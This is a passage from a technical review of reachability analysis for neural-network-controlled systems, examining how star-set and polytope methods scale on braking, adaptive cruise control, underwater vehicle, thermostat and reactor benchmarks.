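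If the output layer is linear, as is usual, the controller with the published weights acts in the first step almost exactly like a fixed matrix multiplying the state. Two of its four neurons have nearly the same splitting line, and their contributions to the command cancel to within 0.0001 over the initial square. The other two are on everywhere in the square. An exact analysis would still cut the square into three pieces, one of them a sliver between the two lines, but the images of these pieces together form almost exactly a parallelogram, so the first convex hull adds almost nothing. From the second step on, the set extends beyond the square, the two neurons that were always on start to cross zero, and the hull can add unreachable states.

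The loop is also unstable. Near the origin, two steps stretch the set, along with any unreachable states it contains, by a factor of about 1.5 in one direction. An over-approximation that is harmless after five steps can easily be too large after ten.

### How polytopes lose the link between state and command

Convex hulls may not be the only source of excess. Tran and colleagues write that the polyhedron method cannot use the relationship between the state and the command the controller computes from it. But Xiang and colleagues call their algorithm exact when it takes no hulls. Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson worked on both papers.

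The 2018 formula for the next set is exact because it pairs each state x in the current set with its own command g(x), where g is the controller, to give the next state Aᵢx + Bᵢg(x). But the algorithm first computes the set of all commands as a union of polytopes in the command space. Each layer passes on only its output polytopes, without the starting states that produced them. When the algorithm reaches the plant, it therefore can't match commands to states, and the natural operation is to add every command to every state, which over-approximates the next set.

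Take the published matrices, and suppose mode 1 acts first and the output layer is linear. If each state keeps its own command, the second state variable lies between −1.34 and 1.34 after one step. Allowing any state to go with any command widens this range by 29 percent, to between −1.72 and 1.72. In this step, losing the link between states and commands adds far more error than the convex hull does, and it may also have contributed to the uncertain verdict after ten steps.

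Polytopes can also preserve the link between state and command if one carries the state through the network as extra coordinates and describes both in one larger space. Tran and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they call the problem unsolvable for polyhedra, although the half-space operations, which already require a lot of computation, would require even more in the larger space. Stars preserve the link without extra work because the state and the command use the same predicate variables.

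### The braking loop

The plant in the 2019 study has two state variables, the distance d to a stationary obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second:

d⁺ = d − v/15,  v⁺ = v + u/15.

Here u is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes, and a control step lasts 1/15 of a second.

Tran and colleagues trained the controller in CARLA, an open driving simulator, using deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands. Training ran for 1,000 episodes and penalised both collisions and stopping too far from the obstacle. The controller reads distance and speed, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons, and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1. Its last neuron limits the output at both 0 and 1, so it can split a star into three.

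The plant takes an acceleration as input, so a second network, with 80 neurons, uses the current speed to convert the brake command into an acceleration. Every step of the loop must therefore keep the brake command paired with the speed that produced it when both enter the second network, and keep the resulting acceleration paired with the right state when it reaches the plant.

For a star, this only means stacking two formulas. If the state is c + Vα, the speed is its second coordinate. On one of the controller's output stars, the brake command is t + wα, where α is the same but must satisfy a few more inequalities. The pair (t + wα, speed) is therefore also a star, and it contains only combinations that can occur. The second network maps this star to stars of accelerations, also written in terms of α, and the plant update follows from the exact algorithm of the first section.

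Tran and colleagues started from distances between 97 and 97.5 metres and speeds between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second, about 91 kilometres per hour. They compared their two star methods with a polyhedron method and an interval method. Both older methods combined the full range of brake commands with the full range of speeds, and after two steps their errors grew so fast that the sets were useless for a safety proof. The star methods still gave tight sets after fifty steps.

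### Merging into a box

Tran and colleagues found that the merged method's error relative to the exact result was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small in the last five.

The error measure compares only the lower and upper bounds of each variable. An interval hull has the same bounds as the set it encloses, so the first merge has zero error by definition, however much empty space the box contains. In Loop 3 of the previous section, for example, a box of area 2 replaces a bent line of area 0, yet the measured error would be zero. An error appears only if the extra states in the box later move outside the exact bounds.

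In the braking plant, merging does not widen the distance bounds if every state in the set receives the same acceleration at each step. Speed differences then stay constant, so the car that starts farthest away at the lowest speed, at a corner of the initial set, remains the farthest away. The merged method also combines the largest distance with the lowest speed at every step, so it obtains the same upper bound. The same argument works for the lower bound. In both methods, the range of distances grows from 0.5 to 1.5 metres over fifty steps. But the exact set is a slanted parallelogram that keeps its initial area of 0.15, while the box around it has an area of 0.45. Two thirds of the box is therefore unreachable, even though the measured error is zero.

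Real brake commands vary over the set, so this is only an approximation, but it suggests that the small error is largely due to the simple plant and narrow initial set. A plant that rotates its state variables into each other would produce a larger error, because a box around a rotated box is larger than the original, and the excess accumulates with every step.

Tran and colleagues checked safety by using the ranges of distance, speed and acceleration to bound the inverse of the time to collision, and comparing this with the inverse of the time that full braking would take. Full braking from 25 metres per second takes about two seconds, or 30 steps, which they set as the shortest period a proof should cover. They proved the car safe for 60 steps. Since the check depends only on the ranges, the empty space in the boxes did not affect it, and exact analysis would have added almost nothing to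 the proof in this case.

They also searched for the highest safe speed in each ten-metre range of distances by raising the speed until a fifty-step analysis could no longer prove safety. The limit was 4 metres per second at 10 to 20 metres, 15 at 50 to 60 metres and 26 at 90 to 100 metres. Some higher speeds may also be safe because the search stops at the first uncertain verdict, although they describe the result as the entire region of safe starting conditions. By the paper's own estimate, a car that brakes fully from 15 metres per second needs only nine metres to stop. We can't tell from the analysis how much of the gap between nine metres and the 50 to 60 metres found by the search comes from the controller's gentler braking and how much from over-approximation.

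### What the run times imply

Tran and colleagues ran both methods on a four-core computer. The first two columns of times below show their measurements. The next two give the average time per step since the previous row, and the last column is the exact figure divided by the merged one.

| Steps | Exact, total (s) | Merged, total (s) | Exact, per step (s) | Merged, per step (s) | Ratio per step |
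|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 | 23.7 | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 532.1 | 83.3 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 831 | 104.44 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 14.1 |

The merged method takes about two seconds per step throughout, as expected when each step starts from a single box. It still splits that box inside the networks, but evidently into a manageable number of pieces.

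The exact method takes about 67 times as long to run ten times as many steps, whereas quadratic growth would give a factor of 100. A quadratic curve through the fifty-step time predicts each of the other times to within about a third. If the work had doubled with every step, as in Loop 1, the fifty-step run would have taken about 14 million years.

The upper bounds on the number of pieces are much higher. The controller's hidden layers have 80 neurons in total, so the crude bound is 2^80 pieces per step from these layers alone. Because the initial set has only two dimensions, the first layer can produce at most 1,276 regions and the second at most 466 within each of those, which still allows about 595,000 pieces per step.

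Tran and colleagues plot the growing number of stars over time but don't list the values. The run times allow a rough estimate. If one exact star took as long to process as one merged box, the last column would be the average number of stars, about 14 in the final ten steps. The real number could be quite different. A small star crosses zero at fewer neurons than a large box and so needs fewer splits, but it has more inequalities, which slow down its linear programs. Four cores can also work on several stars at once.

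Time per step is an imperfect measure of the number of stars. In the table, the exact method's time per step falls from 23.7 seconds in steps 21–30 to 13.2 seconds in steps 31–40, even though the number of stars in an exact analysis never falls. Either the average star became faster to process, or the timings vary from run to run.

### Why the stars multiplied slowly

The initial set covers about 0.004 percent of the region in which the controller operates, a rectangle of area 3,500 formed by distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 35 metres per second. Most neurons will have the same sign throughout such a small set, and only the few whose splitting lines pass through it can divide it.

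The set also moves quickly. At 25 metres per second, the car covers about 1.7 metres per step, while the set starts only half a metre long. If a neuron responds mainly to distance, its splitting line may cut the set in one step and lie behind it in the next. The set meets new lines as it moves, so the total number of cuts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By the line-counting argument of the previous section, the number of stars would then grow at most quadratically, and only linearly if the lines do not cross inside the set. The run times are close to the linear case, in which the total time grows quadratically because the number of stars per step grows linearly.

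The number of stars grows exponentially only if something keeps stretching the pieces back across the same splitting lines. Loop 1 does this by doubling every distance at each step. The braking plant on its own only shears the set, so two cars with different speeds drift apart at a constant rate. The controller could add stretching, but only by braking the faster car less than the slower one. To double a speed difference of 0.3 metres per second in one step, the two accelerations would have to differ by 4.5 metres per second squared, more than a third of the deceleration from full braking. A controller trained to avoid collisions is unlikely to behave this way.

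None of this is a proof, and the timing comparison covers only one controller and one initial set. Six run times are also too few to distinguish quadratic growth from slow exponential growth with any confidence. A growth factor of 1.06 per step would account for the rise in time per step from the first row to the last, although it fits the rows in between less well.

Whether computation time grows quadratically or exponentially would matter for a complete braking manoeuvre. In a simulated run that Tran and colleagues report, the car started 97.3 metres from the obstacle at 25.55 metres per second and took 128 steps to stop, about 1.9 metres short of it. The fifty-step analysis therefore covers less than half of such a stop. Extended to 128 steps, the quadratic curve gives about an hour and a half of computation, and the exponential curve about 18 hours. Both estimates could be too low, because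 the set hardly moves between steps when the car is near standstill, so the same splitting line can cut it repeatedly. A wider initial set would cross more neurons' splitting lines from the start, but the paper gives no exact run times for the ten-metre ranges in its search for safe speeds.

### An underwater vehicle with three networks

In *Case Study*, a later paper from the same group at Vanderbilt University, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle that has to stay at least two metres from the centre of an obstacle. They repeat that the number of sets grows quickly, and they take an interval hull of the plant's state after every step. *Case Study* reports neither star counts nor run times.

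This loop is larger than the braking loop, with eight state variables in the plant and 184 hidden neurons across three networks. One network, with seven hidden layers of ten neurons, stands in for the sonar. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a third network with 50 hidden neurons converts the controller's output into a heading change and a speed. The initial sets are correspondingly small, with each state variable varying by at most 0.0001 in either direction.

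Manzanas Lopez and colleagues computed the exact output of each network but not of the whole loop. They merged the states, and they also passed only the ranges of the vehicle's two position coordinates back to the sonar network. The resulting command stars therefore do not share predicate variables with the full state. Although the algorithm uses stars, as written it combines each command star with the entire state set, so it loses the link between each command and the states that produced it, as the polytope method does.

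In three of the four scenarios, which lasted 24, 29 and 30 seconds, the vehicle cleared the obstacle safely. In the other, it started within 17 metres of the obstacle and heading towards it, and the reachable set touched the unsafe region after 11 seconds. The authors call this result inconclusive because of the over-approximation. Another possible cause is an apparent error in the appendix, which lists one state variable for this scenario as running from −0.0443 to 0.0441, an interval more than 400 times as wide as intended. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign. If the code contained the same error, it could have enlarged the reachable set considerably.

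Tracking dependencies across several networks is still an open problem for star methods. In *StarV*, a 2025 paper on a newer verification tool, Tran, Choi and colleagues call this a key challenge for future work. Their tool can attach a probability to each star and discard those below a chosen threshold, which limits the number of stars without merging them. When it discards stars, the user gets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation instead of its exact value. For a learned cruise controller with five layers of twenty neurons, the tool's verification time rose from 1.77 seconds for ten steps to 29.02 seconds for fifty, about sixteenfold. The exact braking analysis took 26 times as long for fifty steps as for ten.

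## Adaptive cruise control in the NNV tool

More tools have analysed adaptive cruise control than the braking car, but almost all the published results come from approximate methods. These results show how well the loop can be analysed without exact stars, but they are much less useful for estimating how many stars an exact analysis would produce.

### Two cars and a distance rule

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, proposed the benchmark as a test problem for verification tools. A car with a neural network controller, the ego car, follows a lead car in the same lane. The plant has six state variables: the position x, speed v and acceleration γ of each car. For each car,

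dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = γ,  dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − μv².

Here a is the commanded acceleration, which the real acceleration follows with a lag of about half a second, and μ = 0.0001 accounts for drag. Every 0.1 seconds the controller receives the driver's set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It returns the ego car's commanded acceleration. The benchmark has four controllers, with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. They imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step.

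In the test scenario, the lead car suddenly brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance D_rel between the cars must satisfy

D_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

The benchmark's safety rule, described as a collision check, requires a 52-metre gap at 30 metres per second, so a car can break it and still be far from a crash. The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the ego car starts 10 to 11 metres along it at 30 to 30.2 metres per second.

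The controller can satisfy the distance rule without braking. Ignoring drag, five seconds of a constant command a change a car's speed by 4.5a and its position by 10.25a, so braking shortens the lead car's travel by 20.5 metres. In the worst case, the cars start 79 metres apart, and the lead car's higher initial speed adds 9 metres to the gap. An ego car that held 30.2 metres per second would therefore still be 67.5 metres behind after five seconds, about 15 metres more than the rule requires. Drag changes this by about half a metre. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a tool can keep its own over-approximation below about 15 metres for fifty steps.

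### An exact controller and an approximate plant

The drag term makes the plant nonlinear, so the exact loop algorithm for stars does not apply. In their 2019 study, Tran and colleagues combined the star analysis of the controller with CORA, a MATLAB tool that computes reachable sets for nonlinear equations. CORA divides each control step into smaller time steps, replaces the equations with a linear approximation in each, and encloses the error. This produces a sequence of zonotopes, the last of which is the state set at the next control step. The star algorithm then computes the controller's exact output for that set, splitting at every crossing neuron.

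The analysis is therefore exact only within each network call. The set that enters the network already contains unreachable states, and the network's output is exact for that larger set. The method's description also mentions no predicate variables shared between CORA's zonotopes and the command stars. Without them, the plant step must allow any state to pair with any command, the same loss that affected the polytope method. But because each control step starts from a single zonotope, pieces can multiply only within a network call, not from step to step.

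Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's initial positions into ten ranges of two metres and analysed each range separately with each controller:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Ranges proved safe | Time per range (s) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 9 of 10 | 210–265 | 230 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 289–360 | 305 |
| 7 | 140 | 7 of 10 | 393–598 | 483 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 of 10 | 1,762–3,852 | 2,769 |

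The largest controller has a little over three times as many neurons as the smallest but takes twelve times as long to analyze. The plant equations are the same in every row, so the extra time must come from the networks, either directly through more splits or indirectly through larger state sets. Most of the increase occurs between 140 and 200 neurons. Merging after every step does not prevent this kind of growth, because it happens before the sets are merged.

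NNV returned "uncertain" for every range without a proof. These ranges are all at the near end, where the lead car starts closest. Tran and colleagues ran random simulations and found no violations for initial positions between 70 and 110 metres. Between 65 and 70 metres, they found violations for all four controllers, even though the ego car braked.

They conclude that controllers with many neurons are not necessarily good at keeping the system safe, but given the calculation above, the larger controllers are probably harder to analyse rather than more dangerous. To break the rule from an initial position of 90 metres, a controller would have to command an acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared for the full five seconds, which would take the car to about 34 metres per second when its set speed is 30. Such driving would be easy to notice in simulation, so the uncertain verdicts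 are almost certainly due to over-approximation.

Part of the over-approximation may come from the safety check. Tran and colleagues describe a case as uncertain when the reachable set of the distance intersects the reachable set of the required distance. These sets can overlap even if every state obeys the rule, because the smallest distance and the highest ego speed need not occur in the same state. The rule is linear in the state, so a tool could check it on each star with one linear program that minimises D_rel − 1.4 v_ego, which would keep each distance paired with its speed.

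### The same controller with two plants

In the 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues tested a controller with five layers of 20 neurons in a much harder scenario. The lead car brakes with a command of −5 metres per second squared, and the ego car starts 59 to 62 metres behind it at 30 to 30.5 metres per second. If the lead car starts at 29 metres per second, an ego car that held its speed could be less than a metre behind it after five seconds. To satisfy the rule at five seconds from the worst starting state, the ego car would need a constant braking command of about 3.2 metres per second squared, or about 4.7 if the lead car starts at 24 metres per second.

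They analysed two versions of the plant. One is the nonlinear plant in continuous time. For the other, they set μ to zero and converted the equations to discrete time, with the command held constant during each control step. For a linear plant this conversion is exact at the control steps. The text gives the lead car's initial speed as 20 to 30 metres per second, but the results cover six ranges from 24 to 30:

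| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe | 9.60 | unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.45 | unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.82 | unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.80 | unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.24 | unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.12 | unsafe | 372.00 |

For the linear plant, the six analyses took 84 seconds in total with the merged method. The nonlinear plant took 1,907 seconds, almost 23 times as long. Both use the same network, so nearly all of the nonlinear run time went into the plant computation or into processing the larger sets it passed to the network. For a controller of this size, the splits inside the network added little run time once the tool merged the pieces after every step.

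Tran and colleagues call the nonlinear verdicts surprising and attribute them to the controller's training on data from the linear model, which they say makes it perform much worse once there is friction. But over five seconds, friction sets both cars back, each by less than half a metre. A change this small can make a safe loop unsafe only if the controller leaves almost no margin or responds very sharply to small changes in its inputs. A controller designed to hold a fixed distance might well leave almost no margin. The paper does not report by how much the counterexamples break the rule, and ten centimetres would mean something quite different from ten metres.

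### When the reachable set touches the unsafe region

NNV users must use over-approximation when the plant is nonlinear or runs in continuous time, when the controller has smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, or when a linear loop produces too many exact stars to compute in practice.

If an over-approximate set for cruise control overlaps the unsafe region, NNV simulates the loop from 1,000 random starting states. It reports "unsafe" if any run breaks the distance rule and "unknown" otherwise. In the table above, the unsafe ranges of the linear plant took about nine seconds longer than the safe ones, probably mostly because of these simulations.

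A search that finds no violation may have missed a small set of unsafe starting states. If the starting states are uniformly distributed and a fraction p of them leads to a violation, 1,000 simulations miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^1000. This is about 0.00004 for p = 1 percent and 37 percent for p = 0.1 percent. Such small fractions arise easily when several starting values are uncertain. The cruise control scenario has four, the two positions and the two speeds. A violating corner that covers a fifth of each range makes up 0.16 percent of the initial set, and the search would miss it about one time in five. More simulations reduce the chance of a miss, but no number of them can change an "unknown" result to "safe".

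A successful simulation search finds individual starting states that lead to a violation, whereas exact star sets give all of them. Tran and colleagues point out that NNV can construct this complete set for the linear cruise control loop, but they do not print it. Without it, we know only that at least one starting state with a lead car speed between 26 and 27 metres per second is dangerous. The violations could fill this whole range or only a small part of it. An engineer needs to know which to restrict when the cruise control may switch on, or to retrain the controller on the cases it gets wrong.

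Both studies recovered some of this information by slicing the initial set. Ten position ranges or six speed ranges show roughly where the safe starting states end. Narrower slices would show this more precisely and reduce the over-approximation, since a smaller set crosses fewer neurons' splitting planes. Unlike splits at neurons, slices do not multiply over time, so ten slices at the start are still ten after fifty steps. But halving the width of the slices in all four uncertain values requires 16 times as many. For a linear plant, one could also run the exact method only on the slices with an uncertain verdict.

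The current NNV documentation includes a cruise control tutorial, *Control Systems*, by VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt research group that maintains the tool. The tutorial uses the nonlinear plant and the controller with five hidden layers. It selects approximate stars, so the network analysis does not split stars. CORA takes ten time steps within each control step. The safety check only tests whether the distance exceeds ten metres, which the tutorial describes as a simplification of the full rule.

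The printed code also seems to have a sign error. It lists the lead car's variables first but subtracts the lead car's position from the ego car's, so the computed distance is negative whenever the ego car is behind. As printed, the script would report a potential violation at every step. The matrix that passes the distance to the controller has the same sign, so both are worth checking before relying on results from an adapted version of the tutorial.

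### What is known about the exact stars

The 2020 paper repeats that the number of stars increases quickly for the linear plant, but it cites the braking study for this, and its own cruise control results are all approximate. The 2019 cruise control results don't give an exact count either, because the plant step was approximate. No exact star count for cruise control seems to have been published. One reason is that the standard version of the benchmark includes drag, which rules out exact stars.

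The general bounds are too high to be informative. The crude bound for the controller's 100 neurons is 2^100, or about 10^30, pieces per control step. A tighter bound is possible because only three of the controller's five inputs vary; the set speed and the time gap are fixed. In three dimensions, the 20 planes from a layer's 20 neurons make at most 1,351 regions, so five layers allow up to about 4.5 × 10^15 pieces per control step.

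The controller reads the distance between the cars but not their positions along the road, so moving both cars forward by the same amount changes no activation pattern. The splits therefore depend on only three starting values, the initial distance and the two initial speeds. If the set meets new splitting planes at a steady rate, as it seemed to for the braking car, a rough upper estimate is that the number of stars could grow as the cube of the number of steps, compared with the square for the braking car. As with the braking car, exponential growth would require a controller that keeps amplifying small differences, and a cruise controller should reduce them.

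The closest thing to published exact run times comes from StarV, a newer tool that attaches probabilities to stars and supports only linear plants. Tran and colleagues compared StarV with the NeuroSymbolic method on cruise control, again using a controller with five layers of 20 neurons. NeuroSymbolic turns the loop and the property into one large feedforward network and analyses that network. The property they checked concerns the order of events over time.

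| Steps | StarV (s) | NeuroSymbolic (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 13.47 |
| 20 | 5.89 | 76.04 |
| 30 | 9.14 | 137.23 |
| 50 | 29.02 | 356.74 |

StarV's lower and upper bounds on the probability are both 0.9512 for every number of steps, so any unlikely stars it may have discarded made no difference at this precision. This loop has four uncertain starting values, and four independent normally distributed variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means with a probability of 0.9512. Most likely, 0.9512 is the probability of the initial set, and every state in it satisfies the property. The NeuroSymbolic results also indicate that the property always holds.

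If these runs were exact or nearly so, the stars multiplied slowly. StarV averaged 0.18 seconds per step over the first ten steps and 0.99 seconds over the last twenty, between five and six times as long. If the number of stars had doubled at every step, the time per step would have grown about a billionfold between the tenth step and the fortieth. As with the braking car, however, time per step is only a rough guide to the number of stars.

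A long list of stars also complicates computing probabilities. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025), a set of slides on the logic behind StarV, gives the formula for the probability that a run satisfies a property described by n stars. If the stars overlap, the formula adds the probabilities of the individual stars, subtracts those of all pairwise intersections, adds those of all triple intersections and so on, up to 2^n − 1 terms. The largest probability of any single star is a lower bound that takes little computation.

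The slides apply this to a dangerous event in cruise control, in which the cars are too close at some point within T steps and stay too close for the next five. The reported probability is about 3.4 × 10^−9 for T = 10, 1.9 percent for T = 20 and 1.2 percent for T = 30. The probability can't fall between T = 20 and T = 30 for the same initial set, because any run in which the event occurs within 20 steps also counts for 30. Either the settings changed between the runs or at least one pair of bounds is wrong.

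### The benchmark in the ARCH competitions

Since 2019, the friendly competition ARCH-COMP has compared tools on loops with neural network controllers, and cruise control is one of its benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) presented results from four tools, including NNV and CORA, on ten benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted speed-ups of up to tenfold for NNV and JuliaReach, but on a benchmark other than cruise control, in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring.

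NNV still took part in ARCH-COMP in 2025 but not in 2026, when the four tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the cruise control specification with drag, the original initial ranges and a controller with five layers of 20 neurons.

CORA proved this version safe in 3.2 seconds, covering the lead car's full range of initial positions at once. In the 2019 study, the ten ranges for the same size of controller took 3,052 seconds in total, so the new proof is almost a thousand times faster. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speedup. CORA now also passes a different kind of set through the network, the polynomial zonotope, which describes each point by a polynomial in weights that range from −1 to 1. One polynomial zonotope can be curved and non-convex, so it can follow the bend that a ReLU produces more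 closely than a convex set can. It is still an over-approximation, but the user can limit its size.

The other three tools also avoid exact unions. JuliaReach encloses the network's output in zonotopes and uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, for the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the network's input and combines these bounds with Taylor models. If the result is too loose, it splits the set of input states and processes the parts in parallel. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, but it models the controller as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so its results apply to a slightly different loop.

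For most benchmarks, CORA reverses NNV's order and simulates random runs before computing any reachable set for the full problem. If a run breaks the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis to make the counterexample rigorous, because rounding and integration errors could make the simulation wrong. It attempts a proof only if it finds no violation, so it skips the full reachability computation when a violation is easy to find.

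Avoiding the multiplication of pieces does not guarantee a useful answer. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the reachable set exploded over time and that CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. How the controller was trained also matters. The 2026 edition includes two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained in the standard way and the other on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds, but it had to split recursively to verify the standard one, which took 412 seconds.

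## A thermostat and a reactor: counted branches when the controller picks a mode

No branch counts were available for the braking car and the cruise controller, so we used run times instead. Jiang's master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University gives counts for every control step in two loops where the network chooses between a few operating modes instead of computing a force or an acceleration. A thermostat reached 12 branches and a nuclear reactor 38, but most of the thermostat's branches come from a shortcut in the analysis.

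### A network that chooses a mode

A thermostat is a standard example of a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with discrete switches. The room temperature x follows one of two equations:

heater on: dx/dt = K(ρ − x),  heater off: dx/dt = −Kx.

K sets how quickly the temperature changes, and ρ is the temperature the room would eventually reach if the heater stayed on. The heater switches off at 22 degrees Celsius or above, switches on at 18 or below, and otherwise stays in its current mode. The temperature must remain between 17 and 23. Jiang trained a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons to imitate the switching rule, with the temperature and current mode as inputs. It chose the right mode in 98.4 percent of test cases.

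The two equations differ only by the constant Kρ = 15, so the network just has to output 0 or 15. Its last layer is a staircase function, which rounds its input to the nearest permitted output.

At each control step, the analysis represents the current temperature range as a star, passes it exactly through the hidden layers and lists the modes that the staircase can return. Each mode starts its own branch, for which the analysis computes a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain every possible temperature until the next control step. Output stars with the same mode lead to the same branch, so the splits inside the network do not carry over to the next step. A branch therefore corresponds to a sequence of modes, which can cover many activation sequences.

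In the reactor, the temperature obeys dx/dt = 0.1x − h, where h is 50 without a cooling rod, 56 with the first rod inserted and 60 with the second. A rod goes in at 550 degrees, comes out at 510 and is then unavailable for 20 time units. If the temperature reaches 550 and neither rod is available, the reactor shuts down. The network's inputs are the temperature, the mode and two clocks that track when each rod was last in use. It chose the right mode in 92.45 percent of cases.

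| | Thermostat | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden neurons | 20 | 40 |
| Control steps | 21 | 17 |
| First branching | step 4 | step 10 |
| Highest number of branches | 12 (step 20) | 38 (step 16) |
| Mean growth factor of branches | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Flowpipes in total | 129 | 169 |
| Mean growth factor of the flowpipe total | 1.25 | 1.40 |

The reactor has a single branch for ten steps, then three, and 38 six steps later. The number grows by about half per step over those six steps, but the mean growth factor is only 1.35 because it includes the ten steps with a single branch. Jiang averaged the growth factors of the individual steps, so compounding the means gives too many branches, about 19 for the thermostat and 122 for the reactor. Constant factors of 1.13 and 1.26 per step would give the actual counts.

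The growth factor of the flowpipe total is even less informative, because a running total rises even when nothing branches. A loop that kept a single branch for 21 steps would have a mean growth factor of 1.17, not far below the thermostat's 1.25.

### When a range straddles a boundary

A branch divides only if its range contains states for which the network picks different modes. Jiang's slides show the thermostat's initial range of 19.5 to 20.5 degrees rising to about 20 to 21 in the first step, which implies that K is about 0.5 and ρ about 30. With these values, the range first includes the 22-degree boundary at step 4, when it is 21.40 to 22.22. The slides also show the first branching at step 4.

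The reactor starts between 510 and 520 degrees with no rod inserted, and its distance from 500 degrees grows by 10.5 percent per step. At step 10 the range is 527 to 554, which straddles 550. If no rod goes in, the range still straddles 550 at step 16, when it runs from 549.5 to 599. This branch can therefore produce new branches at every remaining step.

Jiang's encoding of the modes as numbers can also add a branch. Before the staircase is applied, the network's output is a continuous function of the state. If some states in a connected range lead to 50 (no rod) and others to 60 (second rod), states between them must produce values that the staircase rounds to 56 (first rod). The extra branch is real behaviour of the trained network, even if the original switching rule does not include it.

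Jiang found that the thermostat's growth factor tended to fall over time while the reactor's tended to rise, and took this as a sign that the reactor is the more complex system. The dynamics of the two plants explain the difference more directly. Each step of the thermostat shrinks a temperature range by about 5 percent, whether the heater is on or off, and narrower ranges straddle a boundary less often. Each step of the reactor stretches a range by 10.5 percent unless the reactor has shut down.

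### Copying the whole range into every branch

Jiang's algorithm gives every branch the whole temperature range, even though each temperature in the real loop leads to exactly one mode. Its staircase step creates one star per mode but leaves the predicate unchanged, so no inequality limits each star to the temperatures that trigger its mode. The next flowpipes then start from the whole initial set, carried forward.

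At step 4 of the thermostat example, only temperatures from 22 to 22.22 degrees should start to cool, but the algorithm also applies the cooling mode to the rest of the range, down to 21.40. By step 8 this branch spans 17.52 to 18.19 degrees. That range includes the lower switching boundary at 18, so the algorithm again applies both modes to all of it. In the branch where the heater stays off, the coldest state falls to 16.67 degrees by step 9, below the limit of 17. Jiang reports a violation of the lower limit between times 0.8 and 1.4 (steps 8 to 14), although the sampled trajectories stay within the limits.

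A controller that follows the switching rule exactly cannot cause this violation. It leaves the heater off only above 18 degrees, and one step of cooling takes 18 degrees to 17.12. It leaves the heater on only below 22, and one step of heating takes 22 degrees to 22.39. The temperature therefore stays between 17.12 and 22.39 for any number of steps. The trained network has little room for error, because leaving the heater off at 17.8 degrees would break the lower limit.

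The copying also inflates the count. Applying the exact switching rule by hand, with the whole range copied each time, gives 11 branches at step 20, close to Jiang's 12. If each branch keeps only the temperatures that triggered its mode, only three branches remain. They contain the starting temperatures for which the heater first switches off at steps 4, 5 and 6, and none straddles a boundary again by step 20. The other eight branches follow mode sequences that no starting temperature can produce.

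In the reactor, the branch without a rod still includes states at 554 degrees that should have triggered one. One step later, these states pass 560 degrees, above which the first rod can no longer cool the reactor. Jiang's branches eventually enter both unsafe regions, above 560 and below 500 degrees. Under the exact rule, the temperature would stay between 500.5 and 555.3 degrees for all 17 steps. That is only half a degree above the lower limit, and the network picks the wrong mode in more than 7 percent of test cases, so the safe sampled trajectories are weaker evidence here than for the thermostat.

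More precise shapes do not solve the problem. For the reactor, polytopes stored by their corners took 93 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for boxes, but covered only 1.7 percent less area in the time-temperature plane. The excess comes from states that do not belong in the branch, which a tighter shape must still contain.

Splitting the star at the step function's thresholds fixes this. The weights of Jiang's input star are the network's inputs, so the new inequalities would directly define which temperatures belong to which mode. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) define the exact analysis of a step function this way for a single network call in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which covers the aircraft advisories in the next section, likewise pairs each box of states with its own command.

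The number of pieces can grow large even when the cuts are correct. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) analysed decision-tree controllers, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold and then choose an action. Their method cuts each box at these thresholds, so every piece is paired only with the action it triggers. It also drops duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action, without changing the verdict. On CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole, they verified an average of 63.8 safe steps out of a target of 200. After they retrained the controllers on the counterexamples, the average rose to at least 92.7. This figure is a lower bound because some analyses ran out of memory.

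### Merging by mode and separating again

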